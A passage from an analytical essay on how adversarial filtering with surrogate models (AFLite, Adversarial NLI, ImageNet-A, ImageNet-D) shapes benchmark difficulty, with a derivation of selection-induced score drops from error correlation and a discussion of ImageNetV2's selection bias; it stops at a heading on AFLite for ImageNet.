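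This design suits AFLite in a way that real data may not. Because the real rule is a curved boundary and the planted shortcut is a straight one, the filter's linear classifiers can detect only the shortcut. With text, the classifiers use the last layer of a network already trained on the task, which the network also uses for its own answers, so they can detect anything it has learned, including what it was right to learn. For example, AFLite removed an SNLI item in which "A man smiles" follows from a sentence about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. The shared words give the answer away, but the answer is also correct and obvious. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove items that are genuinely easy.

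SNLI allows a more direct check. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the second sentence has no legitimate way to decide, yet RoBERTa scored 72.0% this way on the original data. After filtering, it scored 48.5%, so AFLite removed much of a known shortcut, though some of it may remain. With both sentences, RoBERTa's score fell somewhat more, from 92.6% to 62.6%.

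To see what models learn from filtered data, Le Bras and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, on 182,000 that AFLite had kept, and on a random 182,000. They tested all three versions on data from other sources, including HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that answer "follows" whenever the two sentences share words. The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

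| Relation between the sentences in HANS | All 550,000 pairs | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second reuses words from the first | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| The second is an unbroken stretch of the first | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| The second is a complete phrase within the first | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

The version trained on filtered data did best in every row, using a third of the full data. The last row is the least certain, because that version's results had a standard deviation of 15 points across training runs. Le Bras and colleagues report seven other comparisons, covering skills such as logic and tolerance of typos. In those, the filtered version's accuracy was within three points of the full-data model's, higher in four cases and lower in three.

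The gains on HANS appeared where relying on shared words leads to the wrong answer, which is good evidence that AFLite had removed many pairs that teach this shortcut. Another possible explanation is that models learn more from hard examples than from easy ones, whether or not shortcuts are involved. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) describes a related method, DataMaps, which sorts training examples into easy, ambiguous and hard for a given model. Models trained only on the ambiguous and hard examples also did well on unfamiliar data, and models trained only on the easy ones did worse. But if difficulty alone explained the HANS results, the other seven comparisons should have improved as well.

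The benefit was smaller for images. Le Bras and colleagues trained the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite had kept, and it scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 8.5% after training on a random 40%. The discarded images were evidently useful too, since training on all of ImageNet gave 20.6%.

WinoGrande reports in a footnote that RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test when trained on the 9,248 filtered training questions. When trained on 10,234 questions from the full training set, most of which AFLite had rejected, it scored 74.7% on the same test. So RoBERTa learned something from the rejected questions that works on the questions AFLite kept. Either those rejected questions contained more than shortcuts, or the shortcuts survived the filter. RoBERTa may also need some easy questions before it can learn from hard ones.

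The fall to 62.6% on SNLI is harder to interpret because Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data as well as the test. Training only on hard examples might explain part of the fall. Having less training data does not, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% on the original test after training on a random sample of the same size. Phang and colleagues avoided the problem by changing AFLite so that it filters only the test. They train linear classifiers on the training items and remove every test item with a high enough score, with no limit per round. In most cases, the first round removed more than half of the test. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D also filter only the test images, so the models evaluated on them have had ordinary training.

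### Writing questions against a live model

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid writers to fool a model directly instead of filtering a pool of examples. A writer received a passage and one of SNLI's three labels, wrote a sentence to fit them, and immediately saw the model's prediction. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked whether each sentence that fooled the model deserved its label.

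The writers worked in three rounds. Each round after the first used a stronger model that had also trained on data from the earlier rounds. In the first round, 18% of the sentences caused confirmed model errors. In the second and third, between 8% and 9% did, and writers needed almost twice as many attempts. The test sets contain only sentences that caused confirmed errors, so BERT-Large, the first-round model, scores 0% on the first-round test by design.

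A writer who sees each prediction may learn what fools one model, which cannot happen when a filter runs over a fixed pool. Nie and colleagues therefore trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds for the later rounds and chose one at random for each attempt. RoBERTa still scored only about 20% on the test sets from those rounds, below the 33% expected from guessing, so the writers had found weaknesses the copies shared.

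### Recent text benchmarks that keep only shared failures

Several recent benchmarks use rules closer to ImageNet-D's. In *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) began with about 68,000 Korean exam questions that include images. They ran four models in turn and deleted every question that a model answered correctly, which left 3,466 questions, about 5%. Each model received only the questions that the previous ones got wrong, so all four failed every remaining question, and the most expensive model had the fewest to answer.

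*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) applies a similar rule to factual questions, keeping those that none of five surrogate models answered correctly. All five have publicly available weights, so they are separate from the proprietary models under evaluation. The filter therefore doesn't guarantee any proprietary model a score of zero by selecting questions that model got wrong, though its errors may still overlap with the surrogates'.

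Other benchmarks keep more items of medium difficulty. Lee and colleagues note that MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, drops those that more than four of eight models answer correctly. MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, drops those that at least three of four text-only models answer correctly, because a question that can be answered without the image is a poor test of image understanding.

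### How the rules compare

| Test set | Surrogates | Passes | What remains | What the rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Two fixed networks | One | Only the hardest | Whole photographs |
| ImageNet-D | Four fixed networks | One | Only the hardest | Whole generated images |
| SWAG and HellaSwag | Retrained every round | Many | Questions with harder wrong answers | Wrong answers |
| WinoGrande (AFLite) | Fixed embeddings, retrained linear classifiers | Many | All but the most predictable | Whole questions |
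| Adversarial NLI | A live model, replaced between rounds | Three rounds of new questions | Only confirmed errors | Whole questions |
| KMMMU | Four fixed models | One | Only the hardest | Whole questions |

ImageNet-D matches ImageNet-A and KMMMU on all four points. It matches AFLite only in selecting whole items. It matches SWAG and HellaSwag on none of the four, although all three depend on a generator. Like ImageNet-D, Adversarial NLI selects whole items and keeps only items that models fail on.

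Unlike ImageNet-A, ImageNet-D has no described limit on confidence or on repeated confusions. Without a confidence limit, an image that a surrogate nearly classifies correctly can stay in the set. However, ImageNet-D's surrogates are more varied than ImageNet-A's two ResNet-50s.

With a fixed surrogate, examples can enter a test set because of one network's accidental errors, as Wiles and colleagues showed by comparing two random seeds. SWAG and HellaSwag reduce this problem by retraining on a new random split in every round. AFLite does so only in part, because its embeddings never change. ImageNet-D reduces the problem by requiring several fixed surrogates to fail.

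Hendrycks and colleagues say that text filters remove only the easiest examples, while their own filter also removes those of medium difficulty and keeps only the hardest. This description of text filters fits AFLite, which removes a question only if at least three quarters of its classifiers can answer it, but not Adversarial NLI or KMMMU. The more medium-difficulty examples a rule removes, the larger the share of remaining items that the surrogates get wrong, for any reason, including wrong labels.

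What we can infer from a surrogate's correct answers also depends on the information it can use. SWAG's discriminator could detect little besides style, and MMMU-Pro's surrogates are not given the picture, so their correct answers probably rely on shortcuts. ResNet-50 and CLIP receive the whole image and may recognise a dragonfly by its wings or by the pond behind it. The filters behind ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D remove the image in both cases.

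## How large a drop selection produces by itself

How far a filter lowers a target model's score depends on how accurate the models are on the pool and how much their mistakes overlap. Because the calculation is the same whatever the reason for the overlap, its result is a useful baseline for judging the drops on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-D.

### One surrogate and one target

Call the surrogate S and the target T, and let a_S and a_T be their pool accuracies, the shares of the pool that each gets right. The error correlation r measures how far the two models succeed and fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies imply. T's accuracy on the items that S got wrong is then:

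a_T − r × √( a_T × (1 − a_T) × a_S ÷ (1 − a_S) )

The derivation takes three steps:

1. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, both models would be right on a share a_S × a_T of the pool. Correlated mistakes add r × √( a_S × (1 − a_S) × a_T × (1 − a_T) ) to that share, which is just the definition of r rearranged.
2. T is right on a share a_T of the pool. Subtract the share on which both models are right, and what remains is the share on which T is right and S is wrong.
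3. Divide that remainder by 1 − a_S, the share of the pool that the filter keeps.

When the two models are equally accurate, the formula simplifies to a × (1 − r). If both score 95% on the pool and r is 0.5, selection alone lowers T's accuracy to 47.5% on the filtered set.

From a pool of 1,000 images, the filter deleted about 926 of the 950 that T got right and roughly half of the 50 that T got wrong. It did not cause T to make any new mistakes.

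The target's score does not drop when r is 0 and falls to zero when r is 1. A target that falls from 95% to 40% has an r of about 0.58, assuming the surrogate also scored 95%.

When two models are equally accurate, the drop is r × a, so the same correlation produces a larger drop when the models score higher on the pool. With r at 0.5, a 60% score falls by 30 points and a 95% score by 47.5. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored about 94 to 96% on the pool that Zhang and colleagues generated for ImageNet-D, so a very large drop was possible.

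### When the target is better or worse than the surrogate

Two models can have an r of 1 only if they are equally accurate, because otherwise one of them makes mistakes that the other does not. Suppose S scores 90% on the pool and T scores 95%. Their r is highest when all of T's mistakes are also mistakes of S. T then misses half of the images S misses and scores 50% on the filtered set, which is the lowest score it can get. If T is the weaker model, it may miss everything S misses and score zero.

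If models differ only in how far up a common scale of difficulty they get, these limits suggest that every model weaker than the surrogate scores zero on the filtered set. Above the surrogate's level, scores rise steeply. If S scores 90% on the pool, each extra point there adds ten points on the filtered set.

ImageNet-A shows a similar pattern. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared many models' scores on ImageNet-A with their scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories. Models less accurate than ResNet-50, the kind of network used for the filtering, scored close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among the more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

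Taori and colleagues call this bend a "knee" and attribute most of it to the filter. They found none on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2, which were built without filtering by a model. On those sets the first drop was smaller, but later models closed the gap slowly. The factor of eight is not a test of the formula, because ImageNet-A's pool came from the web and nobody reports these models' accuracy on it. The position of the knee is better evidence, because a general weakness of image classifiers would not explain why scores turn upwards at exactly the surrogate's accuracy.

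### Several surrogates

With more than one surrogate, calculating the drop requires an assumption about how difficulty varies across the pool, in addition to the correlations between pairs of models. The numbers in the following example are invented.

In this example, each item has a miss rate, the chance that a randomly chosen model gets it wrong. The miss rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.1 and 1.9. Their average is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 1.9), or 5%, so a typical model scores 95% on the pool. About 69% of items have a miss rate below 1%, and about 2% have one above 50%. Given an item's miss rate, the models' mistakes on it are independent, and nothing in the example represents a shortcut.

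The two parameters act like counts from earlier tests, with 0.1 misses and 1.9 correct answers. Each new failure adds one to the misses. After k surrogates all fail on an item, its expected miss rate is (0.1 + k) ÷ (2 + k), and a new target's expected accuracy on it is 1 minus that rate. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with parameters of 1 and 19, which describe a pool with the same average miss rate but much less variation between items.

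| Surrogates that all failed | Share of the unequal pool that survives | Target's accuracy, unequal items | Target's accuracy, similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 5% | 63% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 48% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 32% | 79% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 19% | 68% |

The first row after the baseline agrees with the formula for one surrogate. In the unequal pool, r is 1/3 for any two models, so the formula gives 95% × (1 − 1/3), or about 63%. In the more even pool, r is only about 0.05.

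Selecting with four surrogates lowers the target's score by 63 points in the unequal pool, and adding four more lowers it by only another 13. After the first four, most of the remaining items have high miss rates, so another failure adds little information. The decline that Zhang and colleagues saw also slowed after four surrogates. We would expect this slowing in any pool that mixes easy and hard items, so it does not favour a shared weakness over ordinary variation in difficulty as the explanation.

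The last two columns also show that a builder cannot predict the drop from pool accuracy alone. Accuracy starts at 95% on both pools, but selecting with four surrogates lowers the target's accuracy to 32% in one and 79% in the other. The builder also needs to know how much the models' failures overlap on that particular pool.

Unlike the surrogates in this example, real surrogates are not interchangeable draws. If the second surrogate is nearly a copy of the first, as with the two versions of CLIP ViT-L/14 used to build ImageNet-D, it fails on nearly the same items, and adding it removes little.

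### Regression to the mean

A single failure is a noisy measurement of an item's difficulty. A model may miss an easy image because of chance variation in its training, and another model, or the same model trained again, will probably get it right. Items picked for an extreme result therefore tend to look less extreme on a second test, an effect called regression to the mean.

In the invented pool, the surrogate fails on 100% of the selected items by construction, while a new model fails on only 37% of them. Nearly a third of the selected items have a miss rate below 20%, so most models would get them right. With four surrogates, only about 0.5% of the selected items are that easy. This is a good reason to use several surrogates, since it removes most of the accidental failures.

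The new model's 37% error rate makes the selected items look much easier than the surrogate's result did, but it is still about seven times the 5% that a typical model misses in the pool. Wiles and colleagues saw the same effect with real networks when a retrained surrogate correctly classified more than a fifth of the items the original surrogate had missed.

Mislabelled pictures are an exception, because accuracy on them does not move back towards the average on a second test. Guo took the ImageNet photographs that all 66 supervised classifiers had missed and tested the classifiers on eight new random crops of each. The classifiers gave the recorded label only 0.7% of the time. The failures were clearly systematic, but most of the labels were wrong.

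### How noisy selection lowered scores on a copy of ImageNet

Noise in the selection can lower scores even when people do the selecting. The best-studied case is ImageNetV2, a test set introduced in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Recht and colleagues built it by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, to find out whether models had overfit to the old test images.

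Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr and showed them to paid workers together with a category name. The share of workers who say an image shows the category is its selection frequency. For the main version of their test set, they drew images so that the selection frequencies in each category matched those of the original ImageNet. Models scored about 12 points lower on this version than on ImageNet.

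They also built a version from the same candidates by taking the ten images in each category with the highest selection frequency. Average accuracy on that version was about 2 points higher than on ImageNet. Changing the selection rule had moved the average score by about 14 points, with the same models and the same source of photographs.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching went wrong because the selection frequencies were noisy. Recht and colleagues had used about ten workers per image, which gave only a rough estimate of each frequency. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a check of this kind, while the Flickr candidates had not and were probably worse on average. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 75% is therefore more likely to have reached it by chance than an ImageNet image with the same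 measured frequency.

They compare this with matching two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. After ten flips of each coin, a few of the fair ones will have landed heads every time. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but another ten flips would distinguish them.

In a simple model of the bias, the true selection frequencies follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β among the Flickr candidates, and α + 1 and β among ImageNet's images. If n workers rate each image, matching produces a mixture of ImageNet's distribution and that of the unfiltered candidates, with a weight of (α + β) ÷ (n + α + β) on the candidates. With α and β both at 2, which Engstrom and colleagues use for illustration, and ten workers, that weight is 4/14, or about 29%. It shrinks as the number of workers grows but never reaches zero.

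Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers rate each image again. ImageNetV2's average selection frequency had been slightly higher than ImageNet's in the original ratings (73% versus 71%), but it was lower in the new ones (80.7% versus 85.2%). They also reran the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the gap in model accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected under their explanation.

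The original drop was 11.7 points, give or take 1.0. The final estimate is that 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, remain unexplained after correcting for the bias. By that estimate, selection accounts for about 8 points, or roughly 70% of the drop. The figure depends on the correction. Reweighting the images by the new ratings left a gap of 5.7 points, and a standard statistical adjustment for the remaining noise reduced it to 4.6. By all three methods, selection accounts for at least half of the drop.

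The four researchers who built ImageNetV2 see the drop as a real failure of the models. They co-wrote *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), which compared 72 models with five trained people after reviewing the labels so that every correct answer for an image counted. Every model still scored between 5 and 8 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet, while each person's scores on the two differed by less than 1 point. The paper concludes that small shifts in the data are a real problem for neural networks, and that the human results prove a classifier can avoid the drop.

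Some of the original gap may also come from how many objects the images show. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) mentions earlier work that pointed to a difference between the two sets in how many images have several valid labels. This fits with the smaller drop that Shankar and colleagues found when they accepted all of those labels.

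The two accounts are compatible. Engstrom and colleagues explain how less clear-cut images got into the new set. Shankar and colleagues show that those images lowered models' accuracy more than that of careful people, who had trained for the task and could consult a 400-page guide. A selection effect can expose a real difference between models and people, but it distorts the comparison between the two test sets, because a reader who assumes that they are equally difficult will overestimate how badly models cope with new photographs.

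Some images were selected for ImageNetV2 because their ratings, by chance, overstated how clear they were. Adversarial filtering similarly selects some images that the surrogate got wrong by chance and that are easier than its failure suggests. The measurements used to select images therefore give biased estimates for the selected set, and an unbiased estimate requires new measurements.

### How far real models fail together

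The formula needs a measured r, and the limited evidence suggests that image classifiers' mistakes overlap a great deal. Guo found that all 66 supervised classifiers missed the same 1,892 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, or 3.8%. If their mistakes were independent, there would almost certainly be no image that all 66 missed, even if each classifier missed half of the images.

Closely related networks overlap most in which images confuse them. In *Confusing Large Models by Confusing Small Models*, Albiero, Mehta and colleagues trained ResNet-50 three times and gave each image a confusion score, which is high when the three networks' combined prediction is spread over many categories. They did the same for other networks and compared the rankings. ResNet-50's scores agreed very closely with those of the larger ResNet-152. Their agreement with the scores of a RegNet, a different family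 of convolutional network, was a little weaker but still strong.

Albiero and colleagues also tested 18 published models, including vision transformers, and all of them made more errors on the images that had confused ResNet-50. At the same level of confusion, larger models and those with more training data made fewer errors. They infer that some of the difficulty is specific to an architecture and some is common to all architectures. The confusion score uses no labels, so wrong labels cannot explain why the networks' scores agree, though they could explain some of the errors.

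There are more figures for language models, but many of them measure something other than r. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

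A filter depends on whether two models fail on the same questions, but this measure covers only questions that both got wrong. Two models could fail together no more often than chance and still choose the same tempting option whenever they did. The measure is more informative about why models fail, because if they were guessing, their wrong answers would be spread across the options.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 models failed together on 1.6% of the questions. If their mistakes had been independent, they would all have failed on about 0.003%, even if each model had got only half of the questions right. A majority vote of the 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, which is another sign that the mistakes did not cancel out.

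*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast real events, their errors had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 across 568 questions. The typical range between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations should not be used directly in the formula, which applies to answers that are either right or wrong. Forecast errors vary in size, and a surprising event will cause large errors for every sensible forecaster, however differently they think.

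### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Two studies from 2025 find that better language models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that pairs of accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often than pairs of weak ones, even after controlling for a shared developer and, where known, a shared architecture. On the leaderboard with 71 models, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 more points of agreement, compared with about 2 for having the same developer.

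*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different measure of similarity, which adjusts for accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to each option. The paper sorted 130 models into five groups by performance and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with capability on two sets of difficult questions. Comparing across developers makes it less likely that the result comes from companies training new models on their older models' outputs.

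If r rises in the same way, filtered test sets will produce larger drops among equally good models. At a pool accuracy of 95%, raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 would lower the filtered score from 47.5% to 28.5%. But new models are usually better than the surrogates used to build an existing test set, and a target that makes far fewer mistakes than the surrogate cannot share all of the surrogate's mistakes. These two tendencies have opposite effects on the drop, and neither study measured r for image classifiers.

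Wrong answer keys could also produce part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so questions with wrong keys account for a larger share of their recorded mistakes. Better models could then appear more alike in their errors simply because they answer the same questions correctly. Ruling this out would require repeating the comparison on questions with carefully checked answers.

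### What a high correlation leaves open

A shared shortcut and ordinary difficulty can produce the same r, and if the pool accuracies are also the same, the formula gives the same filtered score. A high r therefore does not by itself show that two models both rely on grass to recognise cows.

Shared training data can also raise r, even if no model relies on a misleading cue. If ImageNet has hardly any photographs of teapots from above, every model trained on it may fail to recognise them from that angle. Adding such photographs would probably fix this, but it would not correct a model that uses a shortcut, such as recognising cows by their pasture.

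People's answers can help narrow down why models misclassify an image. Shankar and colleagues found that all 72 of their models misclassified 27 of 2,000 images with reviewed labels. Only two of the 27 were also misclassified by all five people, and both showed dogs, whose many breeds were the people's main weakness. Nineteen of the 27 showed objects such as a cup or a nail, and the people were nearly always right on images of objects. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the models' failures because the researchers had checked every answer. A lack of visible evidence is also unlikely, since at least one person could name what was in each of the other 25 images. The models could have failed because they relied on a shortcut or because their training photographs contained too few similar examples.

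## What the unfiltered images and a filtered ImageNet show

The low scores on ImageNet-D could come from the generated images themselves or from the filter that chose among them. Zhang and colleagues published two results that help separate these causes. They scored one model on the images before filtering, and they ran the filter on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which were not made to have odd backgrounds, textures or materials.

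### One model's accuracy before filtering

CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the background images in the pool, 94.02% of the texture images and 93.75% of the material images. It scored 74.64% on ImageNet and 66.91% on ObjectNet. The model rarely failed to recognise an object in the pool because of its background or material, such as a backpack in front of a wheat field or one made of leather.

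Zhang and colleagues point out that models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet-D, even though ObjectNet's photographs vary several attributes at once and ImageNet-D's images vary only one. Before filtering, however, CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 27 to 29 points higher on the generated images than on ObjectNet. ImageNet-D became harder than ObjectNet when the filter removed the images that models could recognise.

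High pool accuracy doesn't prove that odd surroundings are harmless. Zhang and colleagues report no score for plain generated images, such as a backpack with no specified background. If CLIP got 99% of those right, then 96% in odd places would mean four times as many errors. A builder could reasonably say that a robustness test exists to find such errors. But the odd places would have lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, while Zhang and colleagues report drops of more than 40 points for CLIP models.

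### How many names CLIP could choose from

CLIP scored 21 points higher on the background pool than on ImageNet, but that gap is probably inflated. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, acknowledges that the model can choose only among the names it is given, so a shorter list means fewer possible wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues do not state the length of the list for either test, so it has to be inferred from other results.

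CLIP probably had all 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from when it classified the photographs. Zhang and colleagues report 64.06% accuracy for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. *Continual Learning in Open-vocabulary Classification with Complementary Memory Systems* (2023) gives the CLIP developers' figure for the full list as 63.2%, and 59.7% for a rerun with simpler prompts. With only 113 names, the model would probably have scored much higher.

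For the generated images, the list of names was probably the 113 shared categories. In *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, Sahota gave CLIP ViT-B/32 only the names that occur as labels in the finished set, and it scored 25.07%, close to Zhang and colleagues' reported 21.61%. If the original test had used nearly nine times as many names, its score would probably have been further below the rerun's. Also, one of the wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues print is "Mixing/salad bowl", which is ObjectNet's name for ImageNet's "mixing bowl" category.

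The ImageNet scores may also cover only some of the photographs. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-101 scores 77.21% on the full validation set, but the ImageNet-D paper reports 67.66%. Zhang and colleagues probably used only photographs of the 113 shared categories, though a differently trained copy of the network could account for part of the gap. If they did, both tests covered the same kinds of object, but CLIP had far more possible wrong answers for the photographs.

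It is unknown how much of the 21 points comes from the longer list. The list does not affect the comparison between the pool and the filtered set, as long as CLIP chose from the same names for both.

### Splitting the drop in two

Pool accuracy divides the drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-D into two terms:

ImageNet accuracy − ImageNet-D accuracy = (ImageNet accuracy − pool accuracy) + (pool accuracy − ImageNet-D accuracy)

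The first term is the effect of replacing photographs with generated images, including the odd backgrounds, the look of the images and any change in the list of names. It is negative when the generated images are easier. The second term is the selection effect plus any effect of the human check after the filter.

The table applies this to the background images, in percentage points.

| Model | ImageNet | Pool | ImageNet-D | First term | Second term | Total drop |
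|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (surrogate) | 74.6 | 95.8 | 0, by the rule | −21.2 | 95.8 | 74.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (target) | 68.0 | Not published | 20.6 | Unknown | Unknown | 47.3 |
| ResNet-101 (target) | 67.7 | Not published | 12.4 | Unknown | Unknown | 55.3 |
| LLaVA (target) | 79.3 | Not published | 52.9 | Unknown | Unknown | 26.4 |

Only the first row, which is for a surrogate, is complete. For every target, Zhang and colleagues published the total drop but not the pool accuracy needed to split it. They did not release the pool either, so other researchers cannot calculate the missing values exactly.

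The first term is unlikely to explain even half of CLIP ViT-B/16's drop, because the model would then have to score about 44% on the pool. A larger CLIP model scored 96% there, and the two are only 7 points apart on ImageNet and 12 on ObjectNet. If CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 90% on the pool, the first term would be −22 points and the second 69, so the filter would have lowered its score by more than the published drop.

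ResNet-101 is harder to judge. If it scored 40% on the pool, the first term would explain half of its drop. That is more plausible for ResNet-101 than for a CLIP model, because ResNet-101 was trained only on ImageNet's photographs and may do worse on generated images.

The second term can be large even when the models have a real weakness. If odd backgrounds cause most of the failures that the models share, the filter has selected the images on which backgrounds matter, and the backgrounds' effect appears in the second term.

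### The same filter on ordinary photographs

In their second control, Zhang and colleagues collected the ImageNet photographs that all their surrogates failed on and called the set ImageNet (Failure). They do not give its size. They then tested the three targets from their earlier experiment on these photographs.

| Target | ImageNet | ImageNet (Failure) | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.9% |
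| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

All three target models did worse on the filtered photographs than on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated images are about as good as natural ones at exposing failures that carry over to new models. This is a fair argument for someone who wants many hard images cheaply.

The same numbers also suggest that the filter, rather than the new backgrounds, produces most of the drop. Here the pool is ImageNet itself, so the first term is zero and the selection effect is the whole drop. Without any generated images, the drops are 57 points for CLIP ViT-B/16, 38 for LLaVA and 24 for MiniGPT-4, compared with 46, 30 and 17 points on ImageNet-D.

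ImageNet was the harder pool to begin with, so this result doesn't show that photographs are better than generated images at exposing weaknesses. In the invented pool from the previous section, where the average miss rate was 5%, a new target scored 32% on the items that all four surrogates had missed. Raising the average miss rate to 25%, with parameters of 0.5 and 1.5, lowers that score to 25%, even though the drop from the unfiltered score is smaller, at 50 points instead of 63. Likewise, the selection effect on ImageNet-D may be larger than the 57 points on ImageNet (Failure), but partly hidden because its pool was easier.

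The generated images and the ImageNet photographs also differ in their labels. Zhang and colleagues describe a human check only for the generated images. About 29% of the ImageNet photographs re-annotated for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) show several objects or fit several category names. Filtering for images that fool surrogate models tends to select these photographs and mislabelled ones.

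The scores of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also depend on how Zhang and colleagues chose the two possible answers, which are the recorded label and the wrong category that the surrogate model, CLIP ViT-L/14, rated highest. That wrong category is the surrogate's second choice on an image it classified correctly, but its first choice on an image that passed the filter. The filter therefore affects the answer options as well as the images.

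LLaVA scored 41.43% on the filtered photographs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it chose CLIP's wrong answer over the recorded label more often than not. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, so it may have inherited CLIP's mistakes rather than made them independently. Where the label is wrong or incomplete, the two models may also have agreed on a correct answer. On ImageNet-D, LLaVA scored 49.65%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

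### Unfamiliar image style as a further cause

A classifier trained only on photographs may do badly on generated images because it has never seen any. Generated images can differ from photographs in colour, lighting and fine detail, whatever the background. Zhang and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, although they wanted to know whether generated images make good training data.

A ResNet-18 that had trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data, was trained for ten more in three versions. The first used only ImageNet. The second added 111,098 extra ImageNet photographs, and the third instead added the same number of generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The two extra sets had the same number of images per category.

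| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| Generated images that surrogates got right | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Adding easy generated images, none of which the surrogates had failed on, more than tripled the network's score on ImageNet-D. The extra photographs added less than two points, so neither more training nor more practice with these categories explains the gain. The network learned something from the easy generated images that helped it with the hard ones.

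Zhang and colleagues infer that varied pairings of objects with backgrounds, textures and materials can make a model more robust. ObjectNet, which consists of real photographs, gives this some support, since the third version beat the second on it by 1.34 points. But the third version's lead on ImageNet-D was 17.46 points. If the network had mainly learned to ignore backgrounds, more of that gain should have carried over to ObjectNet. Most of it seems specific to images from this generator, though ObjectNet's unusual viewpoints may also have limited the carryover.

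The network may have adapted to Stable Diffusion's style, or learned how Stable Diffusion typically draws a plunger. It may also have been trained on some of the test's combinations, since a single prompt can produce both an easy image and a hard one, and Zhang and colleagues do not say that they kept the prompts separate. Training on plain generated objects would help distinguish these explanations, because if that raised the score just as much, the odd pairings would not explain the gain.

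Unfamiliar style cannot fully explain the low scores, because the network still got 72% of ImageNet-D wrong after the extra training. Models trained only on photographs can also recognise many generated images. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, using 36,000 generated images of 100 ImageNet categories that nobody had selected for fooling a model. GPT-4 wrote prompts at three levels of difficulty, and DALL-E 3 generated the images. An easy image might show a whole golden retriever, and a hard one only its snout and one eye in a pile of leaves.

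They grouped the images into 12,000 sets of one easy, one medium and one hard picture, and tested six networks, three trained only on ImageNet and three trained on captions, as CLIP was. For every network, the most common result was to get the easy and medium pictures right and the hard one wrong. A network that could not cope with generated images would have failed on the easy ones too. DALL-E 3's pictures differ from those of Stable Diffusion 2.1, so style may still affect results on ImageNet-D, for example by causing errors on images that are already difficult.

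Comparing supervised networks with CLIP models does not settle how large that effect is. From ImageNet to ImageNet-D, the supervised ResNet-101 fell by 55 points and the CLIP version by 41, even though three of the four surrogates were CLIP models, which should have made the filter harder on CLIP. This fits the idea that generated images are less familiar to a network trained only on ImageNet. However, the CLIP version also did better on ObjectNet's real photographs, by 43% to 32%, so it may just be more robust in general. It may also have chosen from a shorter list of names on ImageNet-D than the supervised network did.

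### AFLite on ImageNet

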